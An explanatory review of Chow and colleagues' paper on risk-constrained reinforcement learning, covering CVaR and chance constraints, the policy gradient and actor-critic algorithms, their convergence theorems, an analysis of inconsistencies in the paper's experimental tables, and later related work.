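# Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with CVaR and Chance Constraints: The Paper by Chow, Ghavamzadeh, Janson and Pavone

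## What problem does the paper address?

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to act in ways that incur lower costs. The usual aim is to minimise the average cost over many attempts. In *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2018) kept that aim and added a limit on how bad the agent's rare worst attempts may be. One version limits the average cost of the worst attempts, and the other limits the probability of a very costly attempt. They gave learning algorithms with convergence proofs for both versions and tested them on an optimal-stopping problem and on online advertising.

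### Agents, policies and costs

The setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of repeated decisions in which the next state and the cost depend only on the current state and action. For a robot crossing a warehouse, the state could be its position and the action its next move. Chow and colleagues attach two costs to each step. The cost C, such as the seconds the robot spends, is to be minimised. The constraint cost D, such as damage to the shelves, is to be kept within limits. They assume that both costs are bounded and that the robot reaches its target within a bounded number of steps. They defend the bound on steps on practical grounds, since learning software normally stops a run at a time-out anyway.

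A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Adjustable parameters, together denoted θ, set those probabilities. A trajectory is one complete run from the start state to the end. Both the policy and the environment involve chance, so the same policy can produce a low total cost on one trajectory and a high total cost on another. Each policy therefore has a distribution of total costs, and the question is which features of that distribution to control.

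The paper later relies mainly on two tools. The first, a policy gradient method, runs the current policy to sample trajectories, then shifts θ in the direction that should make low-cost trajectories more likely. It doesn't need a formula for how the environment behaves. The second, a Lagrange multiplier λ, handles the constraint by having the agent minimise its average cost plus λ times the amount by which the risk exceeds the limit. λ increases while the risk is above the limit and decreases while it is below.

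A policy can have a low average cost and still occasionally lead to disaster, because a large cost times a small probability can be a small number. Suppose a policy costs 1 with probability 0.96 and 100 with probability 0.04. Its average cost is 4.96, so an agent that minimises the average would prefer it to a policy that always costs 5. The agent would accept a cost of 100 in one run out of 25, on average, to lower its average cost by 0.04.

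Engineers have traditionally handled risk by planning for the worst case. In their survey *Risk-averse autonomous systems*, Wang and Chapman (2021) credit this approach with great success in aerospace, but it requires reliable bounds on what can go wrong, and the resulting policy may be too cautious to use. They place risk-averse methods between worst-case planning and minimizing the mean cost. In these methods, a designer chooses and controls another feature of the cost distribution, such as a percentile.

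### VaR, chance constraints and CVaR

Value-at-risk (VaR), a measure from finance, is such a percentile. For a random cost Z and a confidence level α, VaR is the smallest z such that Z ≤ z with probability at least α. At α = 0.95, policies A and B both have a VaR of 1, because 96% of their runs cost 1.

A chance constraint limits the probability that the cost reaches a given level, such as "a cost of 5 or more in at most 5% of runs". *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization* (Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev, 2008) treats this as equivalent to a limit on VaR. (The difference between "reaches" and "exceeds" matters only if a cost can equal that level exactly.) Policies A and B both satisfy the example constraint, since each costs 5 or more in 4% of runs, but the policy that always costs 5 violates it.

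That conclusion is right in some applications. Chow and colleagues recommend VaR where there is a well-defined failure state, such as a robot hitting an obstacle, and the frequency of failures may be all that matters. The conclusion is a poor one when the size of the loss also matters, because B's VaR would still be 1 if its bad outcome were a loss of a million instead of 100.

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average cost over the worst 1 − α share of runs. For policy A at α = 0.95, the worst 5% of runs are the 4% that cost 10 and another 1% that cost 1, so the CVaR is (0.04 × 10 + 0.01 × 1)/0.05 = 8.2. The same calculation for policy B gives 80.2.

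| Policy | Average cost | VaR | Probability of a cost of 5 or more | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 1, or 10 with probability 0.04 | 1.36 | 1 | 4% | 8.2 |
| B: 1, or 100 with probability 0.04 | 4.96 | 1 | 4% | 80.2 |
| Always 5 | 5 | 5 | 100% | 5 |

Policy A satisfies both a CVaR limit of 10 and the chance constraint. The steady policy satisfies only the CVaR limit, and B satisfies only the chance constraint. So the choice of constraint can change which policies an agent may use.

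The extra 1% of ordinary runs in the sum above is easy to forget. Prashanth (2014), in *Policy Gradients for CVaR-Constrained MDPs*, defines CVaR as the average cost given that the cost is at least the VaR. This is correct for continuous distributions but badly wrong for policy A, where every run costs at least the VaR of 1, so the definition gives the mean of all runs, 1.36. Sarykalin and colleagues warn that when many runs share the same cost, only a fraction of them may belong in the tail, and the calculation has to split them.

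Chow and colleagues avoid the trap by using a formula from Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, the paper that made CVaR practical for portfolio managers:

CVaR(Z) = min over ν of { ν + E[(Z − ν)+] / (1 − α) }

Here ν is a trial threshold, E means the average, and (Z − ν)+ is the amount by which the cost exceeds the threshold, or zero if it does not.

The ν that achieves the minimum is the VaR. Raising ν by a tiny amount increases the first term by that amount. It reduces the second term by the same amount times P(Z > ν)/(1 − α), because only runs with a cost above ν contribute to that term. The sum therefore falls as long as the share of runs with a cost above ν is greater than 1 − α, and stops falling once that share is 1 − α or less. The VaR is the smallest ν at which the sum stops falling.

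With policy A, every run lies above any threshold ν below 1, so raising ν by one unit raises the formula's first term by 1 and lowers the second by 20. Between 1 and 10, only 4% of runs lie above the threshold, so each unit still raises the first term by 1 but lowers the second by only 0.8. The total is therefore smallest at ν = 1, where the formula gives 1 + 0.04 × 9/0.05 = 8.2, as before.

Rockafellar and Uryasev proved, for costs whose distribution has no jumps, that the expression in braces is convex in ν, so a search cannot get stuck at a false minimum. (If a whole interval of thresholds minimizes the expression, the VaR is the left end of that interval.) They also pointed out the practical advantage of being able to compute the CVaR without first knowing the VaR. A learning algorithm can start from a guess for ν and correct it as trajectories come in.

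Chow and colleagues describe CVaR as the average of the "worst-case α-fraction of losses", which is likely to mislead because the fraction in their own formula is 1 − α. The difference is large. Averaging policy A over its worst 95% of runs gives about 1.38, barely more than the mean.

CVaR is never smaller than VaR at the same level, so a cap on CVaR also caps VaR. VaR can also make diversification appear to add risk, because the VaR of two portfolios held together can exceed the sum of their separate VaRs. This cannot happen with CVaR. But CVaR has a major drawback for a learning agent, because it depends on the size of extreme losses, which the data cover worst. Sarykalin and colleagues note that VaR estimates are statistically more stable, and that CVaR can do relatively poorly on new data if the model of the tail is wrong. Prashanth notes a similar problem in reinforcement learning,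 where informative trajectories get rarer and estimation takes longer as α approaches 1. At α = 0.95, about one trajectory in twenty falls in the tail.

### The two problems

Write V(θ) for the average total of C under the policy with parameters θ, and J(θ) for the total of D, which varies from run to run. The first problem has a CVaR constraint:

minimise V(θ) subject to CVaR(J(θ)) ≤ β

The second has a chance constraint:

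minimise V(θ) subject to P(J(θ) ≥ β) ≤ 1 − α

In both problems as stated here, β is the limit on the constraint cost and α is the confidence level. Chow and colleagues swap the letters in the second problem, where α is the cost level and β is the permitted probability. They still call β a "confidence level" there, although it corresponds to 1 − α in the notation used here and would typically be 0.05, not 0.95.

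Both problems differ from the standard constrained MDP, which limits only the average of J(θ). In *Stochastic Optimal Control With Dynamic, Time-Consistent Risk Constraints* (2013), Chow and Pavone called the standard setup arguably the most common but judged it unsuitable where risk aversion is central. Policy B illustrates the problem because it satisfies an average-cost limit of 5.

The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula lets the agent solve the CVaR problem by searching over θ and ν together, rather than θ alone, with the constraint ν + E[(J(θ) − ν)+]/(1 − α) ≤ β. This version has the same solutions as the original. Any policy that meets the original limit also meets the new one when ν equals its VaR. Conversely, the new expression is at least as large as the CVaR for every ν, so any policy that meets the new limit also meets the original. Chow and colleagues also assume that some policy satisfies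 the constraint with room to spare. Without such a policy, the problem might have no solution.

Chow et al. discount future costs in the CVaR problem, multiplying a cost incurred k steps into the run by γ^k, for some γ between 0 and 1. They have financial and marketing applications in mind, where they find it more intuitive to weight current costs above future ones. In the chance-constrained problem they set γ = 1, so a cost counts the same whenever it occurs. Engineers use chance constraints to keep a whole system safe, and a future threat is often as important as a present one.

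This choice matters because, with γ = 0.95, damage of 100 at step 50 adds about 7.7 to the total, so a policy could meet a discounted limit partly by delaying its accidents. Chow and colleagues state that their analysis extends easily to the opposite choice in each problem, and γ = 1 looks like the better default for safety applications of the CVaR version.

### Where the paper came from

Chow and colleagues trace work on risk in MDPs back to 1972, when Howard and Matheson replaced the average cost with the average of its exponential, which penalises large costs heavily. The size of the penalty depends on a parameter that is often hard to choose. Other researchers began using variance in the 1980s, percentiles in the 1990s, and CVaR in the 2000s.

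These methods mostly computed exact solutions, so they could handle only relatively small problems. Bäuerle and Ott showed that an optimal policy under CVaR has to take into account the cost accumulated so far, as well as the current state and time step, which is also true of larger problems. Prashanth cites a 2011 result by Mannor and Tsitsiklis that finding the best policy overall is intractable even when variance is the measure of risk. For that reason he settled for locally optimal policies, as Chow and colleagues did.

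Formulations with risk as a constraint were rarer. One of the two examples Chow and colleagues give in their introduction is a 2013 paper by Chow and Pavone, who solved a risk-constrained problem by dynamic programming, working backwards from the last step. They also objected that a risk measure applied once to the total cost of a multi-step process can misjudge the risk along the way and lead to inconsistent preferences. The decision-maker may rank two options one way now and the other way at the next stage, whatever happens in between. To prevent this, they used measures built up step by step. Their objection applies to the 2018 paper, which went back to a single measure on the total cost. Such a measure is simpler to state and to estimate from trajectories, but it gives up that consistency.

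The other example is *Risk-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2014), in which Borkar and Jain put a CVaR constraint on an MDP. They proposed an offline algorithm and sketched a learning variant. According to Prashanth, an earlier version of their work relied on a strong assumption about the form of the constraint cost.

Prashanth's own paper, posted in May 2014, belongs on the same list. It uses policy gradient algorithms to minimise one cost while keeping the CVaR of another below a limit. In its basic form, this is the first of the two problems above, without discounting. Combining policy gradients with a CVaR constraint on a separate cost was therefore not new in 2018.

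*Algorithms for CVaR Optimization in MDPs* (Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2014), the direct predecessor of this paper, appeared a month after Prashanth's paper. It minimised the average of a cost subject to a limit on the CVaR of that same cost, and had no chance constraint. Chow did part of the work as an intern at Adobe Research. One of the NeurIPS reviewers counted it among the first policy gradient papers to involve CVaR. The journal paper generalises it by giving the constraint its own cost, and adds the chance-constrained problem and the advertising test. Lucas Janson, a statistician at Stanford, and Marco Pavone, from its aeronautics department, joined as authors.

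Chow, Ghavamzadeh, Janson and Pavone submitted the longer paper to the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* and posted it on arXiv in December 2015. They revised it in April 2017, and the journal published it in April 2018 as number 167 of volume 18. Most citations and Google's research listing give the volume's year, 2017, but the journal's record gives 2018.

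## How do the algorithms work, and what is proved about them?

Chow and colleagues turn each constrained problem into a search over a single function, the Lagrangian, which adds a price for breaking the limit to the average cost. For the CVaR problem the function is

L(ν, θ, λ) = V(θ) + λ · ( ν + E[(J(θ) − ν)+]/(1 − α) − β )

The part in brackets is the Rockafellar–Uryasev expression for CVaR, minus the limit β. At the value of ν that minimizes it, it is positive exactly when the policy's CVaR exceeds β.

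The algorithms change θ and ν to lower L, and change λ to raise it. They aim for a saddle point, where no small change in θ or ν lowers L and no change in λ raises it. At such a point the policy must satisfy the constraint, because if the bracket were positive, a higher λ would raise L. If the bracket is negative, λ must be zero, because otherwise a lower λ would raise L. So either the bracket or λ is zero, and L equals the average cost. No nearby policy that satisfies the constraint can have a lower average cost, because it would also have a lower L.

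### One update of Algorithm 1

Algorithm 1 is the policy gradient method. In each round it runs the current policy N times from the start state and records two totals for each run, G for the cost C and J for the constraint cost D. It also computes the run's score, which is the direction in which θ would have to move to make that run more likely. The score is the sum, over the steps of the run, of the gradient of the log-probability of the action taken. The environment's own probabilities don't depend on θ, so they drop out, which is why the method needs no model of them. Three updates follow, with step sizes ζν, ζθ and ζλ:

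ν ← ν − ζν · λ · [ 1 − (share of runs with J ≥ ν)/(1 − α) ]

θ ← θ − ζθ · average over runs of [ score × ( G + λ(J − ν)+/(1 − α) ) ]

λ ← λ + ζλ · [ ν + average of (J − ν)+/(1 − α) − β ]

The threshold ν rises when too many runs reach it and falls when too few do, so it settles near the VaR. Updates to the policy parameters θ make runs with a high combined cost less likely. Scores average to zero under the current policy, so a run's cost matters only relative to the costs of other runs. The multiplier λ rises while the estimated CVaR is above β. If an update takes a parameter outside its permitted range, the algorithm moves it to the nearest permitted value. The range for λ is 0 to λmax.

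Suppose N = 10, α = 0.8, β = 5, ν = 4 and λ = 2. Eight runs have constraint costs below 4, and the other two have constraint costs of 6 and 9.

- **ν:** Two runs in ten reach the threshold, which is exactly the 20% that α = 0.8 allows, so ν stays at 4.
- **λ:** The two runs exceed the threshold by 2 and 5. The estimated CVaR is 4 + (2 + 5)/(10 × 0.2) = 7.5, the average of 6 and 9. That is 2.5 above the limit, so the gradient for λ is +2.5. With a step size of 0.01, λ would rise from 2 to 2.025.
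- **θ:** Each unit above the threshold adds λ/(1 − α) = 10 to a run's cost. The run that cost 6 gets a penalty of 20, and the run that cost 9 gets 50. The other eight runs count only through their ordinary cost G.

Under the chance constraint "at most 20% of runs have a cost of 5 or more", the same ten runs would leave λ unchanged, because exactly 20% of them have a cost of 5 or more. Each of the two bad runs would receive the same penalty, λ, no matter how far its cost exceeded 5.

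Chow and colleagues regard unbiased gradient estimates as the main novelty of this algorithm. Averaged over many batches, the estimates equal the true gradients at the current ν. In the 2014 version, Chow and Ghavamzadeh contrasted this with a policy gradient method by Tamar and colleagues that used a biased estimate of VaR. If ν is not yet the VaR, the expression overstates the CVaR on average, which makes the λ update more cautious than it would be with the true CVaR.

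### Why the three updates run at different speeds

The right threshold depends on the policy, the right policy update depends on the threshold and the Lagrange multiplier, and the right multiplier depends on how the policy responds to it. If all three were updated at the same rate, a proof would have to analyze them together.

Chow and colleagues avoid this by shrinking the step sizes at different rates. Each sequence of step sizes must have an infinite sum, so that the parameters can move as far as they need to, but the squares of the step sizes must have a finite sum, so that the sampling noise dies out. The ratios ζλ/ζθ and ζθ/ζν must also shrink to zero. For example, after k updates the steps could be k^−0.6 for ν, k^−0.8 for θ and 1/k for λ. Each update then behaves almost as if the slower parameters were fixed and the faster ones had already settled. This separation can take a long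 time to develop. With these choices, the step for ν is only about 16 times the step for θ after a million updates.

The proof can then treat the parameters one at a time. As the steps shrink, each parameter's updates follow the solution of a differential equation more and more closely.

1. With θ and λ frozen, L is convex in ν, so ν reaches a minimum.
2. With λ frozen and ν settled, L falls as θ moves, until the gradient is zero or the edge of the permitted range blocks further descent.
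3. With both settled, λ climbs. An envelope theorem from economics shows that the slope of L in λ is simply the bracket in the Lagrangian, even though θ and ν shift as λ changes.
4. If λ stops below its cap, the bracket cannot be positive, and λ must be zero if the bracket is negative. These are the conditions for a saddle point.

If λ stops at λmax, the policy may still violate the risk constraint because the cap keeps λ from rising further. Chow and colleagues call this a spurious fixed point. When it occurs, they double λmax and continue.

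Two steps in the argument look weaker than the rest. The proof that θ stops at a local minimum, rather than at another point with zero gradient, starts by assuming that a better point exists nearby, from which the system would flow back to θ's resting place. But the proof establishes this return only for a resting place that is already a local minimum, which seems circular. The second weak step is the unproved claim that the settled θ varies continuously with λ. If the policy family contains a risky policy with low expected cost and a safe one with high expected cost, with nothing useful in between, θ may jump from one to the other as λ rises, and λ may then go up and down without settling.

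Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025) object in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* that Chow and colleagues show no meaningful relation between the original problem and its Lagrangian version. The objection is too strong for local solutions, because a local saddle point does give a locally optimal policy. It is fair for the problem as a whole, because Chow and colleagues don't bound the gap between the best value of the Lagrangian problem and the lowest cost achievable within the limit. Lee and colleagues prove an exact relation for a different problem, assuming the constraints can be met with some room to spare. They apply the risk measure to the rewards of single steps, so their result doesn't cover a limit on the total damage in a run.

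### Giving the policy a memory

With a CVaR constraint, the best action can depend on what has already happened in the run. With ν = 4, λ = 2 and α = 0.8 as before, suppose the robot can take a shortcut that does 3 units of damage. If it has done no damage so far, the shortcut brings the total to 3 and adds no penalty. If it has already done 3 units, the total becomes 6 and the shortcut adds a penalty of 20. The robot may be in the same place at the same time in both cases, so a policy that depends only on position would treat them the same way.

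Following Bäuerle and Ott, Chow et al. therefore add to the state a number s that tracks the remaining cost budget. It starts at ν, and each constraint cost reduces it. At the end of the run the agent incurs an extra cost of λ(−s)+/(1 − α), which is zero unless s is negative. With no discounting, costs of 3, 2 and 4 take s from 4 to 1, then −1, then −5. The final penalty is 2 × 5/0.2 = 50, the same as for the run that cost 9 in the example above.

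With discounting, the rule is s ← (s − D)/γ. Dividing by γ keeps the budget on the same scale as the current step's costs. At γ = 0.9, the same three costs leave s at about −5.54. Discounting that over three steps gives −4.04, which equals the initial budget of 4 minus the discounted costs of 3, 0.9 × 2 and 0.81 × 4.

The agent now minimises an expected cost in an ordinary MDP whose state is the pair (x, s), where x is the original state. Standard methods can estimate that cost one step at a time, which isn't possible for CVaR in the original state space.

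Wang and Chapman trace the idea back to at least 1977, and note that the larger state space usually requires more computation. Two papers from 2026 still use it. *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* keeps a running total of the cost in the state. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* keeps a running budget instead, also rescaled by 1/γ. The budget changes predictably, so after the agent observes a reward and the next state, the algorithm can calculate how every other budget on a grid would have changed and update them all from that one step.

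As stated, Algorithm 1 doesn't use this memory. Its action probabilities depend only on x, so even a perfect run could only find the best policy among those that ignore past costs. Adding s to the policy's inputs would remove that restriction.

### The actor-critic versions

Algorithm 1 updates its parameters only after complete runs, and its gradient estimates can be very noisy when runs are long. Algorithm 2 adds a critic, which estimates the future cost from each pair (x, s) as a weighted sum of fixed features of the state, with learned weights. After each step, the algorithm computes the temporal-difference error, which is the cost just incurred, plus γ times the estimated future cost from the new state, minus the estimate for the old state. A positive error means the step turned out worse than predicted, so the algorithm adjusts the critic's weights to reduce such errors and changes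 θ to make the action less likely. The critic has the largest step size, followed by ν, θ and λ.

The two versions differ in how they update ν. The fully incremental one uses simultaneous perturbation (SPSA). Since s starts at ν, the critic can estimate the cost of starting with a slightly larger budget, ν + Δ, and a slightly smaller one, ν − Δ. The difference between these estimates divided by 2Δ, plus λ, gives the slope of L in ν, so the algorithm can update ν at every step without waiting for the run to end. However, dividing by a small Δ also magnifies the critic's errors.

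The other version checks only at the end of each run whether s is zero or below. With λ = 2 and α = 0.8, a run that has used up its budget raises ν by 8 times the step size, and any other run lowers it by 2 times the step size. These changes cancel out on average when one run in five uses up its budget.

The Lagrange multiplier λ has a similar timing problem, because the amount by which the constraint is violated is known only at the end of a run. In 2014, Chow and Ghavamzadeh proposed avoiding this problem with a second critic for the constraint. The 2018 paper advises against this for many practical uses because it adds approximation error and slows convergence.

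### The chance-constrained versions

For the chance constraint, the Lagrangian is

L(θ, λ) = V(θ) + λ · ( P(J(θ) ≥ β) − (1 − α) )

The cost level β is given in advance, so there is no threshold ν to learn. The policy gradient version needs only two update speeds, with θ updated faster than λ. In the actor-critic version, s starts at β, and the agent incurs a penalty of λ at the end of the run if s is zero or below. This version updates the critic, θ and λ once per run.

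The same device, an augmented state, also works when the objective is just a probability. *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion* (2025) uses it to minimise the probability that a total reward falls at or below a target. The augmented problem is an ordinary MDP, so dynamic programming can solve it, and the policy does not need to make random choices.

If damage can't be undone, further damage adds nothing to the chance constraint's flat penalty once a run has reached β, so a policy that can see s can learn to stop being careful. Under the CVaR constraint, each further unit of damage would still add 10 to the penalty in the example above. A chance constraint therefore suits cases where the run ends at the first failure, or where a second failure doesn't matter.

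### What the theorems establish

Four theorems cover the four combinations of constraint and method. They share several assumptions: finitely many states and actions, bounded costs, a bounded number of steps, action probabilities that change smoothly with θ, at least one policy that satisfies the constraint by some margin, and step sizes that shrink at suitably different rates. In each case, the policy converges with probability one to a locally optimal policy for the constrained problem as the number of updates goes to infinity.

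| Theorem | Constraint | Method | Main further conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | CVaR | Policy gradient | None |
| 12 | CVaR | Actor-critic | Critic error vanishes; samples come from the discounted occupation measure |
| 13 | Chance | Policy gradient | None |
| 15 | Chance | Actor-critic | Critic error vanishes |

Both actor-critic theorems also require the critic's features to be linearly independent. Theorem 12, which covers the perturbation version, requires the critic error to shrink faster than Δ.

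The condition on the critic is demanding because a weighted sum of fixed features can usually only approximate the true future cost, and more data won't remove the remaining error. Without the condition, Chow and colleagues show only that θ converges to a point where the approximate gradient is zero. Their bound on the resulting gradient error contains the factor (1 + γ)/(1 − γ)², which is 780 at γ = 0.95. The actual error may be much smaller, but the bound guarantees little unless the critic is very accurate.

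Theorem 12 assumes that states are sampled from the discounted occupation measure, which is the distribution of visited states when a visit at step k has weight γ^k. One could sample from it by stopping each run with probability 1 − γ at every step and using only the state where the run stops. Algorithm 2 instead follows the policy and learns from every step, so the proof does not cover the algorithm as written. At γ = 0.95, a visit at step 50 should count about 8% as much as one at the start, but the algorithm gives both full weight when it updates θ. Chow et al. point out that other discounted actor-critic methods of this type have the same problem. They leave a proof for samples that come from following the policy to future work, as Chow and Ghavamzadeh did in 2014. Theorem 15 avoids the problem because it has no discounting, which is another reason to prefer γ = 1 for safety applications.

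None of the theorems guarantees a global optimum. At best, the final policy has the lowest cost among similar policies in the chosen family, and a very different policy might meet the same risk limit at a much lower cost.

The convergence proofs also give no rate, so a user can't work out from them how many runs are enough. Later work has supplied rates for related problems. Panda and Bhatnagar (2023), in *Finite-Time Analysis of Three-Timescale Constrained Actor-Critic...*, studied algorithms that update a critic, a policy and a Lagrange multiplier at three different speeds. They proved that bringing the squared gradient of the Lagrangian below ε takes on the order of ε^−2.5 samples, ignoring logarithmic factors. By that bound, a tenfold reduction in ε takes about 316 times as many samples. But their constraints limit long-run average costs, not CVaR, and their guarantee is only for a stationary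 point. *On the Approximation and Convergence of Distributional Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2024) treats CVaR without a constraint, and gives a number of updates proportional to 1/ε.

The theorems put no limit on violations during training. They guarantee only the policy reached after infinitely many updates, and λ rises only after the risk estimated from sampled runs is too high. In the ten-run example, λ rose by about 1%, so the next ten runs would come from almost the same policy, whose estimated CVaR was 7.5 against a limit of 5. In a simulator those runs would use only computing time, but a robot learning in a real warehouse would actually cause the damage.

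## How well do the methods work?

The convergence theorems don't establish how good the learned policies are or how much data is needed to learn them. Chow and colleagues tested their algorithms on two simulated problems, one about when to buy goods and one about which advertisements to show. In both, the constraint limits the tail of the same total the agent optimises, so neither tests the separate constraint cost that the journal paper added to its 2014 predecessor.

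### The optimal-stopping test

A buyer has to purchase goods within 20 steps. The price starts at 1, and at each step it doubles with probability 0.65 or halves with probability 0.35. Waiting costs 0.1 per step, and γ is 0.95. The buyer minimises the average total cost under one of two constraints. Either the CVaR at α = 0.95 may be at most 3, or the cost may reach 3 in at most 5% of runs.

Chow and colleagues set the number of training trajectories to 500,000. They trained each algorithm until its parameters settled, then ran the final policy 10,000 times.

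| Algorithm | Constraint | Mean cost | Standard deviation | CVaR | VaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | None | 1.177 | 1.065 | 4.464 | 4.005 |
| Policy gradient | CVaR | 1.997 | 0.060 | 2.000 | 2.000 |
| Policy gradient | Chance | 1.994 | 0.121 | 2.058 | 2.000 |
| Actor-critic | None | 1.113 | 0.607 | 3.331 | 3.220 |
| Actor-critic, perturbation version | CVaR | 1.326 | 0.322 | 2.145 | 1.283 |
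| Actor-critic, end-of-run version | CVaR | 1.343 | 0.346 | 2.208 | 1.290 |
| Actor-critic | Chance | 1.817 | 0.753 | 4.006 | 2.300 |

All five constrained policies meet their limits, and the two unconstrained ones would fail either limit. The constraints' effect on mean cost varies a lot. With policy gradients, the CVaR constraint cuts CVaR from 4.464 to 2.000 but raises the mean cost by 70%. With the perturbation-based actor-critic, it cuts CVaR from 3.331 to 2.145 and raises the mean cost by only 19%.

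The last row is a warning about chance constraints. That policy meets its limit comfortably, with a VaR of 2.300, yet its worst 5% of runs cost 4.006 on average, more than the 3.331 of the unconstrained actor-critic. The chance constraint's flat penalty allows this. (The policy gradient version did not have this problem.)

Each row describes one trained policy. Ten thousand test runs are plenty to measure that policy's costs, but they don't show how much the results would have differed with a second training run.

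### Unused slack

The CVaR-constrained policies have a CVaR of 2.0 to 2.2 when the limit is 3, so they are more conservative than the limit requires. Chow and colleagues attribute this to local optima and cite two earlier papers with the same problem. They suggest using a linear combination of the risk-neutral and risk-averse policies. They argue that because the mean and CVaR are convex, some combination must match the limit exactly and cost less than the risk-averse policy.

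This works if the agent picks one of the two policies at random at the start of each run and keeps it for the whole run. As the share of risk-neutral runs goes from 0 to 1, the CVaR changes continuously from 2.000 to 4.464, so it equals 3 at some share. The mean falls in proportion to the share.

The gain is modest, though. The convexity that Chow and colleagues cite applies to adding costs, as when an investor holds two assets. Mixing runs has the opposite effect, because the CVaR of the mixture is at least the weighted average of the two policies' CVaRs. The risk-neutral policy could therefore be used in at most 41% of the runs, and the mean cost would be at least 1.66. The perturbation-based actor-critic already achieves a mean cost of 1.326, with a CVaR well under the limit. The bigger problem for the policy gradient method is that it found a poor policy.

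Convexity also gives no guarantee about a policy that blends the two policies at every step. For example, one policy might steer a robot to the left of a pillar and the other to the right. Both are safe, but a robot that chooses between them again at each step may drive into the pillar.

### The printed set-up does not fit the table

Both the journal version and the preprint give the purchase cost as max(K, c), where c is the current price and K = 5. Every purchase would then cost at least 5. The cheapest option would be to wait all 20 steps, which would cost about 3.08 after discounting (1.79 for the goods and 1.28 for waiting). No policy could meet a limit of 3 or achieve the reported means of 1.1 to 2.0.

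Perhaps the formula should read min(K, c), which would fit the paper's description of K as a "maximum cost threshold". But then buying immediately would cost exactly 1 in every run, which is lower than the mean, VaR and CVaR in every row of the table. Waiting wouldn't reduce the average cost either, since the price rises by an average of 47.5% per step. The policy with the lowest average cost would therefore also have the lowest risk, and the constraint would have no effect.

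The perturbation-based actor-critic agent usually seems to have waited until the deadline and then been charged nothing for the goods. Without the worst 5% of runs, its average cost is 1.283, which equals its VaR, so nearly all of the remaining runs must have cost the same amount. The discounted cost of waiting for 20 steps is also 1.283.

If all the algorithms were run on the same simulation, the rows are still comparable with each other, and they support the claim that the constraints shorten the tail. But the size of the trade-off between mean and tail is specific to a problem that the paper doesn't describe correctly, and nobody can work out from the printed set-up how far any of these policies is from the best one.

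### The advertising test

The second test uses an Adobe simulator trained on data from the website of a Fortune 50 company. At each of 15 steps, the agent sees 31 numbers describing a visitor and picks one of four classes of advertisement. Each click earns a reward of 1, discounted at γ = 0.98. The agent maximises the average return while keeping the average of the worst 5% of returns at 0.12 or more. Chow and colleagues applied only the CVaR constraint in this test and used a million sample trajectories.

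| Algorithm | Mean return | Standard deviation | Reported CVaR | Reported VaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | 0.396 | 1.898 | 0.037 | 1.000 |
| Policy gradient with CVaR constraint | 0.287 | 0.914 | 0.126 | 1.795 |
| Actor-critic | 0.581 | 2.778 | 0 | 0 |
| Actor-critic with CVaR constraint | 0.253 | 0.634 | 0.137 | 1.890 |

According to the paper, the worst 5% of returns improve from 0.037 to 0.126 in one comparison and from 0 to 0.137 in the other, enough to meet the target, but mean returns fall by 28% and 56% respectively.

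The figures in the VaR column cannot be the levels below which the worst 5% of returns lie, though they should be. If 95% of visitors had a return of at least 1.795, the mean would be at least 1.7, but the reported mean is 0.287.

The CVaR column has a similar problem. Even a click at the last step is worth about 0.75, so a visitor's return is either zero or at least 0.75. With a mean of 0.287, at most 38% of visitors can have clicked. The worst 5% must then all be visitors who never clicked, so their average return is 0, not 0.126. The same argument rules out 0.037 and 0.137.

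The VaR and CVaR columns make sense if someone swapped 5% and 95% in the calculation. VaR would then be the level that only the top 5% of returns exceed, and CVaR the average of the lowest 95%. This is a guess, but it fits all four rows, and the paper's verbal definition of CVaR contains the same mistake. If it is right, the constraint spread clicks over more visitors, whereas the unconstrained actor-critic got all of its clicks from fewer than 5% of visitors. But the worst 5% of returns stayed at zero throughout, so the table does not support the paper's claim that its algorithms guarantee a lower bound on worst-case revenue.

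### Learning from a few bad runs

Later researchers mostly criticised how little the agent learns from each batch of runs. The algorithms of Chow and colleagues still learn about the ordinary cost from runs outside the tail, which methods that optimise CVaR alone discard.

*Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg et al., 2022), which Chow and Ghavamzadeh co-wrote, gives the sharpest version of this criticism and calls the problem "blindness to success". In its test maze, a short path to the goal passes through a zone where a guard is present in 20% of runs and takes an average of 32 points. Reaching the goal earns 16 points, and each step loses 1. Taking a longer path around the zone gives the best results in the worst 5% of runs. But early in training, the worst 5% are runs that met the guard or never reached the goal, so the optimiser never learns from a run that reached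 the goal by the long path.

The gradient can also vanish completely. Suppose a robot does exactly 10 units of damage in 25% of its runs, and the CVaR limit is 5. Cutting the 25% to 24% leaves the worst 5% of runs just as bad, so the CVaR is still 10 and its gradient is zero. In Chow and colleagues' algorithm, λ would keep rising but would be multiplied by zero. Doubling the cap on λ, their remedy when it gets stuck there, wouldn't help. A chance constraint would reflect the improvement, because it depends on how often bad runs occur.

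Greenberg and colleagues quantified this problem for methods that optimise CVaR alone. If the worst 25% of runs all have the same return, an agent that optimises the worst 5% with batches of 400 runs has less than a one in ten million chance of escaping this flat tail within a million updates. Flat tails do occur in practice. At one stage of training in the maze, as many as 90% of runs reached neither the guard nor the goal, and all of these had the same low return.

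Their own algorithm, CeSoR, starts by learning from all runs and gradually restricts training to the worst ones. A separate sampler makes difficult conditions more common in training, such as the guard appearing, and the algorithm reweights the runs to correct for this. Sampling directly from the worst 5% would cut the variance of the gradient estimate at least twentyfold. Chow and colleagues had listed importance sampling, the general idea behind this sampler, as future work. CeSoR beat the standard CVaR method on both mean return and CVaR in the maze, a driving task and a server-allocation task. However, it needs control over the training conditions, which is available in a simulator but mostly not in a real warehouse.

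### Estimating the tail from all the runs

Another way to use more of the data is to learn the whole distribution of costs and estimate the tail from it. In *WCSAC*, Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021) assumed that future costs follow a normal distribution. The average of the worst 10% is then the mean plus about 1.75 standard deviations, and every run helps to estimate both. The method is also off-policy, so it can reuse experience from earlier policies.

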